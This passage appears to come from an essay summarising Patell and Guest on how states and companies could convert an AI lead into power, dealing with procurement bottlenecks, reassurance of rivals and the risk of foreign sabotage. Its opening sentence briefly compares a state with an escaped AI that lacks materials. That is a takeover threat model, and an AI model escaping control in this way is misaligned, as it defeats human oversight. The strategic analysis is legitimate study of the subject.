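A state would have the materials that an escaped AI lacks, so its difficulties would come later in the conversion process. Even brilliant designs would have to go through the kind of procurement and production that held back the Pentagon's Replicator programme. The state would also need to reassure its rivals, which Patell and Guest think would be hard if the rivals were certain it was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Rivals would have reason to doubt a promise not to attack, because the gains from breaking it would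 be enormous and the leaders who made it might change their minds or leave office. Reassurance is easier if rivals are unsure that such an advantage is possible, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent a war.

A company has fewer means of its own than a state and is subject to a government, but it may frighten foreign governments just as much. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. A company with a large lead in AI could therefore provoke sabotage by a foreign state. It would have no army to deter the sabotage and would have to depend on its own government for protection.
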